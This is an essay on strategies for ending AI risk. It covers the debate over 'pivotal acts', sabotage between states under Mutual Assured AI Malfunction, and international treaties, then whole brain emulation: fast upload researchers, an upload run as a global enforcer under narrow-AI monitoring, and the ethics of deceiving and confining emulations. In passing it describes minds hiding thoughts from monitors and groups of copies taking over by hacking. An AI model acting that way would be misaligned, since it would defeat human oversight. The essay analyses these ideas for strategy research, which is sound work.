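The debate rests on a disagreement about how dangerous situations become safe. In the discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a critic called the concept a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a messy, ambiguous problem with a tidy one that turns out to be harder. Here the messy problem is reducing the risk from AI, and the tidy one is naming an act that would settle it. People enjoy inventing such acts, often involving nanomachines, but the critic thought this was the harder problem. To show how unusual such acts are, the critic challenged readers to name one from the past three billion years.

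The defender was unimpressed by the challenge, because AGI would be new and would have causes particular to it. The defender argued that the tidy version only looks harder because it is specific enough for people to see the difficulties. On this view, people who stay vague can feel hopeful without making a plan or facing its drawbacks.

The critic accepted that decisive intervention sometimes works. A squad of soldiers could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, shooting everyone and shutting the reactor down properly. But most of a nuclear plant's safety comes from other sources. For AI, the critic suggested finding and strengthening forces that push in a good direction, such as profit, professional culture and useful theory. For instance, developers may put more effort into alignment as systems grow more powerful, because customers get more use out of a system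 that does what they want. The critic did not expect this incentive to be sufficient alone, but thought that enough such forces could put the world on a safe course without any event that people would recognise as important at the time.

In the discussion of Critch's second essay, the same disagreement came partly from how people pictured the space of possible AI systems. If abilities improve smoothly, there will be warnings, and many small corrections can add up. But if AI suddenly becomes able to do every kind of science, corrections that suited earlier systems may all fail together. The critic suggested that pessimists accept desperate acts because they have less to lose by gambling. The defender rejected this description and compared a pivotal act to a particular key for a particular lock.

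The charge of a wrong-way reduction is fair against people who think the whole job is to find one clever act. It is less convincing against the question behind the concept, which is how the danger ends. Engineers at a nuclear plant can say what would happen if each of its many layers of defence failed, and they learned much of this from accidents that people survived. Nobody can yet say what would happen if each layer of defence failed in a world with several competing AGI projects.

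### Sabotage between states

Critch was mostly concerned with how companies would react. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, considers how states would react. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten the power of every other state, and that its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

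Hendrycks and his co-authors called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the argument relies on the largest training runs needing huge, conspicuous data centres that a rival can find. The rival can then recruit a saboteur, launch a cyberattack or, at the extreme, fire missiles. A single rival is enough to stop an attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought MAIM was already the default, but they wanted states to make it more stable by agreeing which projects were acceptable, building data centres far from cities and allowing AI-assisted inspections. They combined it with controls on the spread of chips and models, and efforts to keep the United States competitive.

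*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a secret government project to reach superintelligence first and keep a monopoly, because nobody could hide it and rivals would treat it as a threat. A planned pivotal act looks much the same from outside. A group that can shut down every other AI project in the world has the dominance that other states fear, whatever its motives. If the paper's theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is correct, rivals would attack the project while it was still training the AI, and a sincere promise to use the AI only once would not protect it. To avoid attack, the builders would have to let their strongest rivals take part, and the plan would begin to change from one group's act into a process shared by several.

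*On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* takes the idea seriously but doubts that it describes the world as it is. Deterrence works only if everyone knows it does, so a government has to believe that some other major power takes superintelligence seriously and will escalate to stop it, and that the escalation will either succeed or end in total war. North Korea correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to keep it from getting nuclear weapons. Superintelligence is a much vaguer threat than a bomb, so a government could easily persuade itself that a rival's project wasn't a serious concern.

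The sabotage might not achieve much either. Developers keep backups, and a delay of a few months may change nothing. Sabotage will get harder for people as AIs do more of the research and check it for errors, and companies will be harder to hack if they start to take security seriously. Missile strikes on data centres would be more effective but could start a nuclear war. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves count keeping the arrangement stable among the "wicked" problems, which keep changing and have no final solution.

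If these doubts are justified, a team planning a pivotal act might not be stopped, because its rivals would fail to notice or would back down, but it could not count on this. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* describes the worst case as a real threat that the other side does not believe. A team confident in its own good intentions would be especially likely to disbelieve such a threat.

### Who would have the right to do it?

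Even a pivotal act that succeeded without a war would give very few people enormous power. One critic said that the phrase "a small number of specific concrete tasks" was a polite description of a superintelligent weapon, and that people should not try to reach a good future through an AI-assisted worldwide coup. The critic argued that they should first seek an agreement, with some way to discourage reckless behaviour, and consider anything less consensual only if that failed.

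Another critic thought the idea tries to turn a political problem into a technical one. A ban on building AGI restricts human freedom, and having an AI enforce the ban does not settle who had the right to impose it.

A supporter of pivotal acts disputed the charge that they amount to a coup, arguing that some of them involve no attack on anyone. For example, a team could use its AI to upload people, who would then work on alignment and try to persuade the world honestly to step back from the danger. The supporter also argued that by the time anyone was sure attempts at agreement had failed, it would probably be too late to prepare anything else. This is a problem for any rule that keeps force as a last resort. It is a reason to prepare early, but it has little bearing on whether a private company should do the preparing.

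Having a government carry out the act would help only partly. A government can at least claim to represent its own citizens, but not people abroad, who would have as much reason to resent its control as a company's. One commenter also found it hard to imagine the officials of an American intelligence agency all agreeing to launch such an operation for the sake of a moratorium.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the citizens of most countries would at first have little say in what the United States and China decided. But those two countries could check each other, and any member could leave. Nobody would have either protection against a laboratory that had already disabled all its rivals.

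### From AI-enabled acts to international agreements

In 2017, MIRI hoped that a careful project would use a minimal AGI to end the acute risk period. Its governance researchers now favour an international halt, which they compared with three alternatives: the United States runs a national project and comes to dominate the world, private companies continue with little regulation, or states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Scher and colleagues recognise that their draft treaty has serious downsides but think that a race to superintelligence is worse.

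Others who took the old plan seriously have changed their minds in the same way. The supporter who defended uploading no longer thinks AI-enabled pivotal acts are the best way forward. That supporter would prefer international agreements to ban dangerous technology, followed by research on enhancing people until a later generation is better able to solve alignment. *The Problem*, an essay that expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, also asks governments for a rapid policy response.

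A treaty carried out by many states is close to what Critch meant by a pivotal process, but the supporter of uploading came to it for a different reason. Critch objected that planning a pivotal act frightens people. The supporter gave up on the act because alignment, even for a limited task, no longer seemed achievable in time. Someone who reasons this way could return to the old plan if alignment turned out to be easier than expected, but Critch's objection would still apply.

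Events in autumn 2026 are an early, incomplete test of whether governments and companies will act together. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. Later that month, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI. A few days later, according to the Associated Press, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditing. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

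In 2022 many people in these discussions doubted that leading companies would ask for a slower pace or that the two governments would discuss the subject. Critch's hope that outsiders would start to help now looks more reasonable. Wentworth's doubt has also held up, because none of these steps requires anyone to stop training more powerful models. The dialogue could begin the gradual plan that MIRI imagines, but only if it leads to limits that inspectors can check.

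## Why would uploading people help?

Uploading would let a few people think faster, so they could get more done before dangerous AI arrived, whereas an international ban delays dangerous AI to give people longer to prepare. Because an upload is software, its operators could run it faster than a living brain, copy it, pause it, or restart it from a saved state. It would also begin with the values of the person it came from, so nobody would have to write those values down for a machine.

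Writers have proposed three ways to use uploads. In one plan, uploads do alignment research and hand their results to other people. In another, an upload runs the enforcement system and stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. In the most ambitious plan, which *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes, an upload makes itself more intelligent and then somehow prevents AI from killing everyone.

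These plans require different amounts of trust. Other people can check a researcher's proof before they rely on it. An upload in charge of enforcement would have power over every laboratory in the world, and people might find out only afterwards how it had used that power. An upload that rewrites its own mind may stop being the person others decided to trust.

### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

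In Arbital's example, a task AI uploads fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times human speed. They would do 500,000 researcher-years of work in one calendar year, and each of them would live through about 27 years per calendar day. According to Arbital, this alone could plausibly decide whether a later AI achieves nearly all of the available value or almost none.

Half a million researchers working for a year at ordinary speed would also do 500,000 researcher-years of work, but they might achieve much less. Suppose solving alignment takes twenty ideas, each takes five years to find, and each must be found before anyone can start looking for the next. The work would then take a century at ordinary speed, however many people shared it. The uploads could finish it in four days. They could also spend ten subjective years on an approach, find that it fails and start again, which people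 in a race don't have time to do. Nobody knows whether solving alignment requires finding ideas in sequence like this.

The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of uploads ("ems"), has criticised similar calculations. In *Researcher Returns Diminish* he considered the claim that huge numbers of fast uploads would finish ordinary AI research almost instantly. He pointed out that hardware costs rise with speed, so Arbital's fifty researchers would need about as much computing as 500,000 uploads running at human speed. He also thought that progress in a field grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. By that rule, 500,000 researchers would achieve 100 times as much as fifty (√(500,000 / 50) = 100).

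Hanson expected extra speed to bring diminishing returns as well, but this is less certain. Returns diminish partly because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work, which a person who thinks for longer can avoid. They also diminish because researchers solve the easy problems first, which would affect fast thinkers too. The gain for the fifty uploads might therefore be between 100 and 10,000 times. Even 100 times would be very large if they had to solve only one problem.

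Thinking faster does not speed up physical experiments. To uploads thinking 10,000 times faster, a one-hour experiment would seem to last nearly fourteen months, and training an AI model for three months would seem to take 2,500 years. They could pause themselves while they waited, but the rest of the world would catch up in the meantime. If a project normally spends 1% of its time waiting for equipment, the uploads would finish it only about 99 times faster. This matters because much current alignment research consists of training and testing AI models.

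Ordinary computers would also seem slower to the uploads, so a one-second calculation would seem to take nearly three hours. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon counted it as an advantage that uploads would speed up along with computers, making it easier to keep track of the AI programs they were testing. Some supporters of uploading add that people who think this fast could approve an AI's decisions one by one, which would be far too slow for anyone else. The uploads would therefore be better at supervising an AI than at running many experiments on one.

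The researchers would also have to stay mentally healthy. A one-hour conversation with someone outside would take up more than a year of an upload's life, so the fifty would mostly have only each other for company. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical emulation whose performance drops sharply after about a hundred years of experience without a reset. At 10,000 times normal speed, that would happen within four days. Resetting the researchers would restore their health but erase everything they had learned and not written down. The group might therefore work more like a university with many generations of staff than like fifty people who think for thousands of years.

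### From a limited AI to uploads to an aligned one

Salamon suggested that a partly controlled AGI could produce uploads, who could then build a more sophisticated AGI. Another supporter of this sequence wanted the last AI to follow coherent extrapolated volition, the indirect goal Yudkowsky proposed. The first AI would only have to solve an engineering problem, because the uploads would use human judgement to work out what the last AI should value.

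The sequence also makes a short lead more useful. Salamon noted that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a project with the same lead ran its uploads at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 years to design safety measures. A six-month lead at 10,000 times human speed would give them 5,000 years.

With that much time, the project might not have to attack anyone. But if a rival was about to launch a dangerous AI before the uploads finished, they would have to stop it, and the plan would become an enforcement plan.

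Creating the first uploads is still difficult, because an AI that can invent a brain scanner is already very capable, and its builders have to control it before they have any uploads to help them. They also need to know that the scanner copied the researchers faithfully. A complete failure is easy to notice, but a slight change in fifty people's judgement might not be, and those fifty would go on to design an AI that affects everyone else.

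### Turchin's upload in charge of enforcement

In the working draft *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin took up the option he had set aside when he designed his narrow AI police. He argued that alignment is hard because it involves two agents, a person and a much more capable machine. If the AI were itself a person, there would be only one agent and the problem would mostly disappear. But the upload might still not want what the other eight billion people want.

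Turchin claimed several more specific advantages. An upload has human values and common sense, so it would understand an order in context. It would start with ordinary intelligence, which its operators could increase in small, reversible steps by running it faster or adding copies. People already know how other people tend to go wrong. He also believed that an upload could not hide its thoughts, because they take the form of inner speech. That is doubtful, since people have many thoughts they never put into words, and the operators would first have to learn to read inner speech from simulated neurons.

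Turchin thought an upload would find it hard to improve itself because its code would take up about 10^15 bytes, far more than it could hold in mind. That would make redesigning the whole brain hard, but programmers regularly improve programs that none of them fully understands by changing one part and seeing what happens. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) described how people could do this with uploads by trying different teaching methods or simulated drugs on thousands or millions of copies and making the next generation from the best. He expected most changes to the brain software to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive.

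Turchin also estimated that running an upload 1,000 times faster would improve its performance only by a factor of about the logarithm of 1,000, which is three in base 10 or about seven using the natural logarithm. That is reassuring if the upload controls a police force. But if the same rule applied to research, running Arbital's fifty researchers 10,000 times faster would improve their performance only four to nine times, so it is hard to argue both that speed adds little power and that it would save alignment research.

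Turchin wanted the first upload to be someone who had prepared for years by studying moral philosophy, programming and AI safety, rather than whoever happened to have donated a brain to science. The candidate would also have to accept frequent copying and restarting. Doctors would then end the candidate's life and scan the brain. Turchin compared this person to an astronaut, but thought Western societies would probably forbid the sacrifice. He recognised that someone who looked ideal might be a psychopath. He would have preferred a council of different minds, but thought many copies of one person might be enough.

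Narrow AI would surround the upload and try to correct its human weaknesses. It would record the upload's thoughts, keep its emotions within limits, reward useful behaviour, look for signs of mental illness and prevent unauthorised copying.

### Which of Turchin's replies work?

Turchin listed the main objections to his plan and answered most of them. One is that small copying errors might turn human values into something that only resembles them. His best reply was that people could test the upload and fix its problems as they appeared, because one upload would not kill everyone as soon as it started running. A single person running at ordinary speed on a closed computer gives the operators many chances to learn from mistakes, which is an advantage over a machine that starts far above human level. But good behaviour in a laboratory does not show how someone would behave with control over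 the world's computers.

Another objection is that people can be terrible, and Turchin noted that Hitler was human. He answered that bad behaviour is not the human default and that narrow AI could correct it. Most people behave decently, but they live among others who can stop them from behaving badly. Turchin also listed traits that would make a person a poor Nanny, including hunger for power, changing moods, thoughts of revolt and a wish to go on living after the job is done. The upload might also feel like a prisoner or a slave. A system strong enough to suppress all of this would hold much of the real power, and whoever programmed it could control the police.

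Turchin was also too quick to dismiss the worry that uploads would not stop somebody else from building a superintelligence, and might even help them do it. He replied that his upload's job would be to prevent this. But the upload could do that only with access to every laboratory, and getting that access was already the main difficulty with his narrow AI police.

Hidden flaws are harder to deal with. An upload could behave well for the wrong reason, like software meant to recognise tanks that has learned to recognise sunshine instead. Turchin answered that messy systems such as neural networks have outperformed tidier ones. But better performance is little evidence that they are safe.

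Goertzel worried that a close copy of the brain might be hard to turn into a Nanny. Turchin replied that people know the human brain better than any other AI, because no other AI existed yet. But people know much more about human behaviour than about how a brain stores a promise or a grudge. Their experience would help them manage an upload through conversation, as they would a colleague, but it would not help them work out which neurons to edit.

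Turchin mentioned the ethical concern about enslaving a person inside a computer, but he did not answer it.

### Would an upload keep the person's values?

According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Bostrom gave two of the main reasons for thinking that uploads would be safer than other AI. People could reason about an upload much as they reason about each other, and its motives should be similar to theirs. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) adds that the choice of the first person to be uploaded matters a great deal, because the copy will start with that person's memories, personality and values.

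*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) raises the possibility that an upload would behave less morally than the original person because its surroundings and abilities would be so different. Friends can vouch for how a volunteer has behaved with a body, a family and roughly the same abilities as everyone else, but they have never seen how the volunteer behaves when able to experience 27 years in a day or delete a copy of themselves.

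The copy might also be inaccurate in ways that take time to appear. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* considers a project that cannot measure everything in the brain and uses machine learning to fill the gaps. Machine learning tends to find something that works, which is easier than finding what the brain does. The resulting emulation might match a person closely for thirty seconds but slowly become more alien, because it learns from experience in an inhuman way. A short interview would not reveal the problem. Comparing the upload with the living person over several months might, but that would be impossible if the scan had killed them.

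An upload that improves itself could also damage its values by accident while editing its mind, or become so much more capable than everyone else that power corrupts it. The same essay still argues that a true upload would probably be worth the risk, because the alternative may be extinction. This argument is weaker if a ban could also prevent extinction.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calls the safety case for uploads weak. It argues that uploads are not obviously more trustworthy than AI, and that people could probably learn about human values more cheaply from living people and language models. The point about learning values seems right, but the research plan mainly needs uploads for their speed, and it can use people with imperfect values as long as others check their work. A volunteer would also have decades of known behaviour, which no new AI has, although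 that record would be more useful for deciding whether to trust them as a researcher than as a world ruler.

### Why a world of uploads might not last

Salamon expected a world with uploads to change. If human researchers can design AGI, simulated researchers can design it faster, so uploads would lead to AGI unless something stopped the research. Uploads could also change society before AGI arrived. A government could keep restarting its uploaded officials from a moment when they were loyal. A group of copies of one person could take over by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking their computers.

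She saw several possible outcomes for such a world, including human extinction, permanent totalitarianism, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself with or without human control. She thought uploads probably made the better outcomes more likely, mainly because people could prepare safety measures in advance for minds they already understood, and because a leading project would have more time. But she was unsure whether anyone could make uploads come first.

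Shulman explained how copying could change how people cooperate. An employer could save an upload when it is most alert, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy when the job is done. This could make the upload several times more productive, but only if the copies accept deletion. Shulman called copies that care more about their shared aims than their own survival a "superorganism", by analogy with an ant colony.

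Competition could favour these groups. If anyone can copy a skilled worker, wages will fall until they barely cover the cost of the computer the worker runs on. A group whose members agree to deletion can then outbid uploads who want to go on living. Companies might also alter uploads' minds to increase output, even at the risk of insanity or a change in values, because companies that refused would go out of business. After many rounds of competition, the surviving minds might value little that people value now.

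The same loyalty could make war more likely. Shulman imagined a state that can destroy its rival with a surprise attack but will lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would be horrified by that prospect, but for a superorganism, losing 90% of its copies might be no worse than its daily deletions, since it could quickly replace them.

Uploading people could also help a government enforce its laws. There could be one police copy for each of the other residents, and regular resets would prevent the copies from changing their views. A government could use them to protect a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent. Two countries that distrust each other could send joint inspection teams made up of copies loyal to each side. The inspectors could report violations in short public messages and then return to a saved state, so they could not carry military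 secrets home. This might help with a treaty like the one MIRI's researchers drafted, but resetting the inspectors to keep them trustworthy would also erase everything they learned on the job.

Hanson thought Shulman had exaggerated the benefits of shared values. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argued that even people who want exactly the same thing can coordinate badly, and that keeping their values the same has large drawbacks. Copies that adapt to different jobs become different people, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned. If everyone keeps restarting from one standard copy, the group will learn less. He expected copies to coordinate largely through property rights and contracts instead. For example, an upload could agree before being copied that the copy would end when it could no longer pay for its computer.

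Hanson's argument suggests that a single superorganism running the whole economy is less likely. It is a weaker argument against a takeover by an army or police force, which could accept some inefficiency in return for loyalty. Contracts are also useful only if someone can enforce them, and the government may be unable to do so if copies outnumber the police or are the police.

For a small project, the immediate problem is theft. Someone who steals an upload's file has a copy of the person and can run it without permission. According to Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), publishing brain emulation technology openly would make it safer if people could keep the computers secure, but more dangerous if they couldn't. They tentatively favoured openness. Even if it published its technology, a project with fifty uploads would have to keep the researchers' files private and secure its computers before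 it uploaded anyone.

### How should people treat an upload?

If an upload is a person, deleting it may be killing and keeping it in a closed computer may be imprisonment. Bradley and Saad examine this problem through a fictional company that builds an emulation called Emma in the 2080s. Emma combines scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not an upload of any one person. To test whether she is safe, the company lets her think she has escaped and watches what she does. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. One stage of this lasts about ten million years for her but less than two calendar years.

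Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs Emma: wrongful creation, destruction, infliction of suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting (limiting her abilities for other people's benefit) and disenfranchisement. The company has safety reasons for much of this treatment. For instance, to find out what Emma would do in the real world, it has to make her believe she is already there. Making her safe therefore conflicts with treating her well.

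Uploading a willing volunteer would avoid some of these problems. The copy would begin as a complete adult rather than a confused average of many brains, and the volunteer could agree in advance to confinement and monitoring. But consent has to be informed, and a volunteer who knows exactly how the tests work may be able to see through them. Volunteers could agree to some unspecified deception, as people do in some psychology experiments. The copy might also change its mind about taking part, and Bradley and Saad doubt that earlier consent is enough after someone's psychology changes drastically. The copy would need a way to withdraw that the project could not remove by editing its mind.

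Saving a backup instead of deleting a copy doesn't fully solve the problem. If nobody ever restarts the backup, the pause may be little different from death, and somebody has to pay to keep the file. Restarting every backup would create more and more people who need computers and all remember the same family and friends. Philosophers also disagree about whether someone survives in a copy, which matters to a volunteer whose brain will not survive the scan. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, just over a third leaned towards thinking that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies.

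Bradley and Saad argue that the project could not make up for the harm by giving its uploads pleasant lives, because doing someone a favour does not make it acceptable to punch them, and making one copy happy does nothing for another that the project has already deleted. People also disagree about whether a large population of poor uploads would be good. In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, Hanson noted that some consider uploads on subsistence wages an abomination, while others think vast numbers of lives worth living would be a great benefit.

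Nobody can yet prove that an upload would be conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance that Emma has moral interests comparable to a person's. Even at 1%, ten million years of testing Emma would amount to an expected 100,000 years of testing someone with those interests. Similar questions would arise before anyone uploaded a human. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) considers emulated animals, whose moral status is also uncertain, and proposes judging their treatment by analogy.

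Supporters of a pivotal act could answer that the survival of humanity justifies wronging a few uploads. Bradley and Saad are suspicious of similar excuses because people have often committed atrocities against outsiders for the supposed good of their own group. They also point out that if every company mistreats its emulations for fear that a worse company will win the race, the companies create the race they fear. They do not claim that ethical treatment is impossible, but a project that expects an emergency to excuse almost anything has little reason to look for a better method.

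Mistreatment would also make uploads less safe. People would trust an upload partly because it has ordinary human feelings, and a person with those feelings may resent deception, confinement and the deletion of their copies. The research plan could reduce this risk by letting the fifty researchers rest, speak to people outside and stop when they wanted to. This would give the operators less control, but they would need less if the researchers could only send out ideas for others to check. It would be much harder to give these freedoms to an upload that runs the world's enforcement system, because everyone else would want to be able to switch it off.

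## What would it take to upload a human, and how close is it?

Nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of any animal's brain, even that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

They distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation can produce the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. For example, a program that looks up a fly's response to sugar in a table of past experiments is a simulation. It would be an emulation if its model taste neurons excited the same chain of cells as in a real fly, ending with the one that extends the mouthpart. The difference matters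 because people would rely on an upload in untested situations. A copy that works for the same reasons as the original should behave like the original there too, whereas the table would have no entry for those situations.

Their standard for a minimal emulation requires a model to have nearly all of the brain's neurons, an accurate map of the connections, several types of cell, and timing fine enough to follow individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses that most neurons use to signal. A model that meets this standard can still be a poor copy of the brain.

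### From a living brain to a running copy

The work starts while the brain is alive, because a preserved brain has no activity to measure. Researchers record the activity of as many neurons as they can and, in animals, switch some of them on or off with light to see which others respond. After death, they preserve the tissue with chemicals, take the brain out and cut it into slices that are often tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Slicing destroys the brain, so researchers get one attempt per person.

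An electron microscope can photograph every synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to the next, but it reveals little about the chemistry. Expansion microscopy can show some of the chemistry, because technicians can attach coloured labels to particular proteins. They embed the tissue in a gel that swells, which moves small structures far enough apart to see with ordinary light. X-ray imaging is faster because X-rays pass through much thicker pieces of tissue, but it is less mature.

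Software then traces each neuron through the stack of images to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and people correct the software's mistakes. The connectome doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another or what makes a given neuron fire. Researchers have to infer both from the recordings or, if they have none, from each cell's shape and chemistry. They then turn the connectome and these inferences into equations. The simplest equations treat a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. More detailed ones divide it into compartments and track the currents through its membrane.

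The running model also needs a body or a substitute for one. The team has to convert light and sound into the signals that a real eye or ear would send, turn the brain's outputs into movement or speech, and supply the hormones a body would produce. Finally, the team compares the model's behavior with the original's and checks whether its neural activity matches recordings they didn't use to build it.

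### Results from worm to human

The table summarises what Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025.

| Organism | Neurons | Wiring mapped down to synapses | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Whole nervous system, in several individuals | About half |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections unfinished | About 80%, roughly once a second |
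| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, mostly uncorrected | Up to a million, or 1.4% |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% of the brain, mostly uncorrected | About 100 |

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans since 1986, but it hasn't been enough to reproduce all of the worm's behavior in simulation. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl but cannot yet learn. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, put 136 simulated neurons into a simulated body, which moved along a chemical gradient in a realistic zigzag.

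Most of the missing information is about how the worm's cells behave. Researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few of them. One team activated neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules, and no simulation of the worm includes them. Two worms of the same age can also differ in 40% to 50% of their synapses, and nobody knows how much this matters.

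A young zebrafish is transparent, so researchers can watch activity in most of its brain through a microscope. They have to hold the fish's head still, and the recordings are about a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons. One team recorded over 70,000 neurons in a single fish for two hours and is now mapping the same fish's connectome. Few other datasets combine wiring and activity from one animal.

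The most encouraging result comes from the fruit fly. People spent 33 person-years correcting the software's tracing of a female fly's brain. Philip Shiu and others then used the map to model over 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Their model had only one adjustable number, which set how strongly each synapse affects the next cell. They chose its value from the fly's known response to sugar, and the model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mainly about feeding and grooming.

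That result is impressive given what the model leaves out. Its neurons don't fire until something stimulates them, and it omits direct electrical connections between cells and the slower effects of brain chemicals. The result suggests that wiring explains a lot about quick, largely inborn reactions, but it is much weaker evidence about what an individual has learned.

In mice, recording neural activity becomes the main obstacle. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and no foreseeable method will record the whole brain cell by cell. Mapping the brain's structure is more feasible because preserved tissue lasts as long as the imaging takes. Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, and a whole mouse brain is about 45 times as large. Even with a finished map, researchers would have to predict how most neurons behave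 from their structure and chemistry.

The largest human sample came from a patient having epilepsy surgery. Software found about 16,000 cells, but people had fully checked only 104 of them when the team released the data. Each took over 3.5 hours. At that rate, checking every neuron in a human brain would take about 150 million working years. Recording neural activity is just as limited. During operations, surgeons have inserted probes that record about 100 neurons at once for 10 to 20 minutes.

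Better software is reducing the labour needed to map a brain. The original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At that rate, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. To map a human brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost to about one cent per neuron, even though human neurons are much larger and more complicated than a young zebrafish's. Images of a whole human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The best compression methods could reduce that by a factor of up to 128, to about 20 million terabytes.

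Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a shortage of experimental data limits the field's models more than anything else. One team has already simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on a cluster of graphics processors, but it had no human connectome to base the connections on. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend measuring wiring, chemistry and activity in the same individual worms, fish and flies, finding out which details matter, and using that knowledge to interpret scans of mammals. This order seems right, but some lessons may not carry over to mammals. For example, many of the worm's neurons signal with gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes.

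### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In early March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly walking, grooming and feeding. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, then seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the emulation covered over 125,000 neurons and controlled a virtual body in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The brain model was Shiu's. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a survey he co-wrote, discloses that he owns shares in Eon.

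The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, rejected the claim in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. The virtual body already contained routines for walking and grooming, and the brain model only switched them on, so even random signals could have made the body move like a fly. The surroundings were so simple that there may have been only one sensible action at each moment. The glowing neurons in the video came from a separate model of the fly's visual system, trained to detect motion. Carboncopies still thought Eon had combined earlier work cleverly.

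Shiu's published tests, which had a 91% success rate, compared the brain model with experiments on real flies. They did not involve a simulated body, although Futurism reported that the model had predicted the simulated fly's motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The published tests are good evidence for the brain model, and the video adds little to that evidence.

Neuroscientists at the University of Washington tested the reasoning behind Eon's claim with a deliberately absurd model, *The digital sphinx*. They connected the worm's unchanged connectome to a fly's body through an ordinary neural network, which they trained to copy the movements of real flies. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs, so a convincing walk is poor evidence that the brain model behind it is correct.

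Peer reviewers of *The digital sphinx* agreed the challenge to Eon was justified, but they wanted a more careful experiment. One asked whether a randomly connected network would have worked just as well. Another pointed out that worms crawl rhythmically, so the trained network might have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits to drive the legs. This reviewer also asked how anyone would have known the result was meaningless if the model had contained a fly's brain instead of a worm's.

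Carboncopies proposes checking whether an emulation's neurons fire in the same patterns as the animal's, including when the animal is doing nothing. An upload should also have the memories of one individual. In a 2023 discussion of uploading, one participant suggested testing whether an uploaded worm remembers where it had learned to look for food. Eon's fly model doesn't meet this standard because it is generic.

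### What would it cost to scan a human brain?

That discussion, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, was about a plan by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad. He thought it might produce human uploads before 2040 with unlimited funding. The other participants included Anders Sandberg, who wrote a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation with Bostrom, and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI.

The main version of the plan uses expansion microscopy. A human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanding it 11-fold in each direction multiplies its volume by 11^3, or 1,331, to about 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope can image about 10^4 cubic microns per second, or 10^-14 cubic metres, so imaging all of it would take 1.9 × 10^14 seconds of microscope time. Finishing in ten years, or about 3 × 10^8 seconds, would require about 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each,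 they would cost roughly $120 billion, excluding research and running costs.

The microscopes would fill a building about the size of Tesla's factory in Nevada, at one per square metre. Sandberg thought mass production would make them much cheaper. If the price falls by 20% each time the total number built doubles, then after 19 doublings the last ones would cost about 1.4% of the original price. This assumes production starts from a single microscope. If manufacturers had already built 1,000, only about nine doublings would remain, and the last microscopes would cost about 13% of today's price.

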